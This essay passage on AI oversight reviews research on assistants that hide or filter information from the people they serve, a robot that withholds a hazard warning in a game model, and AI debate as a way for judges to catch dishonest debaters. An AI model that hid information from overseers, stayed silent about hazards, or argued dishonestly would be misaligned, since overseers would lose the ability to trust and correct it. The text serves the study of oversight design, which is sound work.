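In the paper's simplest example, an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Not running it is worth 0. Without a log she shouldn't run the experiment, because its average value is −0.5. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on,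 even though the log may show that its installation failed.

The paper's first theorem extends this to every such game in which the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person's observations determine everything the assistant has observed. These games always have a best pair of strategies in which the assistant never interferes and the person can take what she sees at face value.

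#### When the assistant knows more

The result changes when the assistant knows something the person doesn't. In another example, a person asks for a list of available software versions, and only the assistant knows which will work on her machine. If six versions are available and two will work, she has a one in three chance of picking a working one from the full list. The assistant can't talk to her but can remove versions from the list, so it removes the four that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every best pair of strategies involves this kind of interference.

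This only seems to contradict Good's proof that free information never makes a rational person worse off. If she knows the assistant's rule, the shorter list gives her new information, because she can infer that every version on it will work. More generally, another of their theorems states that if the definition of interference takes account of the assistant's whole strategy and the person knows that strategy, at least one best pair of strategies involves no interference.

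The distinction applies to a selector. Suppose 50 runs contain the same fault, and the selector removes 49 of them as duplicates. An overseer who knows this rule and how many runs each transcript represents loses almost no information, but one who doesn't know the rule may think the fault occurred only once.

The assistant also loses its reason to interfere if it can send the person unlimited messages, since it can show her the full list and tell her which versions will work. But the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even where an assistant can send text, because reading takes time, and people and AI systems sometimes misunderstand each other.

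#### Learning what the person wants, and making her choice easier

An assistant may also interfere with what someone sees to find out what she prefers. Suppose it will later have to choose between two types of computer for her, but today she is choosing between two of the same type. Her choice won't reveal which type she prefers, so the assistant may make one of them look like the other type. She could avoid this by agreeing on a code with the assistant, such as picking the first computer to indicate one preference, but few people would do that. If she and the assistant can message each other freely, it has no need to interfere, even if she always picks what looks best at the time.

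Human error gives an agent another motive to show a person less information. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which a person picks the better of two options more reliably when the difference in value is larger. In their example, one command setting is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells the person which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values that setting at the average, 4. At one level of reliability, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she picks the worse setting more often when she knows the difference is only 1.

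This gain is tiny and depends on the model of error. In the calculation, the manual does harm because the person learns from it that the choice is unimportant, not because it is long. But the theorem shows that for any person who makes errors of this kind, however rarely, there is a game in which the best assistant hides information from her, even if it has no private information.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the reward. With more private information, it did better by hiding more products, though hiding too many meant losing information that only the person had. When the person's choices were almost random, the best assistant hid all but one product, which made the choice for her. This is all theory and simulation with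 one person and one assistant, and nobody has tested it on people.

An overseer therefore can't tell from an omission alone whether an assistant was protecting her interests or its own. She can give a well-intentioned agent less reason to hide anything by letting it explain what it left out and why, while keeping the originals where it can't change them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it.

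### Warnings that nobody would act on

Giving an agent a way to warn people is not enough if they ignore the warnings. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyses a game between a supervisor who knows what she values and an AI that knows how good its proposed action is. The AI can go ahead or ask, and if it asks, she can trust it or step in.

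Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The action is worth 430 if it is safe and −840 if it is hazardous, and the operator believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The expected value is 49, so she would let the robot continue. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. The robot's sensors have detected that the shelf is about to give way, but asking the operator lowers the payoff by 100, and she would tell it to continue. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the load falls.

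The failure disappears if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and the operator knows this. When it asks, she knows the hazard is real and stops the robot, whatever she believed beforehand. Tong assumes the robot is only 50% sure that the operator would object to the damage. Even so, this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking, and it would be worthwhile at any chance above 12%.

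Too many false alarms would bring the problem back. If 30% of actions are hazardous, the robot could ask about up to 84% of the safe ones as well, and its asking would still raise the operator's estimate of the probability of a hazard above 34%. If only one action in 1,000 is hazardous, the robot could ask about no more than 0.2% of the safe ones to have the same effect.

Over repeated decisions, the operator may learn from accidents, but each accident does harm. The robot can also ask even though she will ignore it the first time, so that she takes its later warnings seriously. Tong shows when this is better than never asking, but leaves open the best strategy over many rounds. The model also gives the robot and the operator the same reward. An agent with other goals might stay silent even if she would act on its warning, so she may need another source with a reason to warn her.

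### Competing selectors

Reviewers could get missing information from a second AI that gains by exposing what the first leaves out. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to win. They hoped a weak judge could then supervise much stronger systems, because each debater would point out the other's false claims.

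Their early experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge did not. The honest debater named the correct digit and the dishonest one named another. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time until they had revealed four or six in total, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Another version was harder for the honest debater because the dishonest one didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

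| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, no digit named in advance | Honest debater wins, digits named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When both digits were named in advance, a picture counted as a win only if the honest debater defeated all nine possible lies, each in a separate game. It did so for 88.9% of pictures when the debaters revealed six pixels. Naming the digits made a large difference because the honest debater could choose pixels that were evidence against a specific lie.

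The result shows that competing selectors can do far better than random selection when the judge sees very little. But the experiment favoured debate in several ways. The debaters could not falsify a pixel, and they planned each move with 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge. The researchers decided in advance which debater would be honest, so the experiment didn't test whether training would make debaters honest. The judge wasn't a person, and digits are much simpler than an agent's transcript.

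Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels with some ink. The rule prevented an honest debater from refuting a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Competing selectors that can only choose excerpts from a transcript could likewise be unable to show that the agent left something out. They should therefore be able to point to a missing step, and the reviewer should be able to check that it is missing.

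A later paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), treats debate as a game and relates it to other ways of breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty with debate. An honest debater may know that a long argument is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step.

In tests, debate between language models has helped judges who lack information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote passages, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit on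 questions about hidden texts, but on other kinds of task the results were mixed when compared with judges answering directly. The UK AI Security Institute still lists the assumptions under which debate fails as an open question.

A reviewer of transcripts is in much the same position as those judges, because the debaters can read a record that the reviewer has no time to read. The company could have one model argue that a run is sound and another that it is faulty, let each pick three excerpts, and ask a reviewer to decide in six minutes. It should first try this on runs with known verdicts, including some where the fault is an omission. It should also keep auditing a separate random sample of runs to catch faults that both models overlook.
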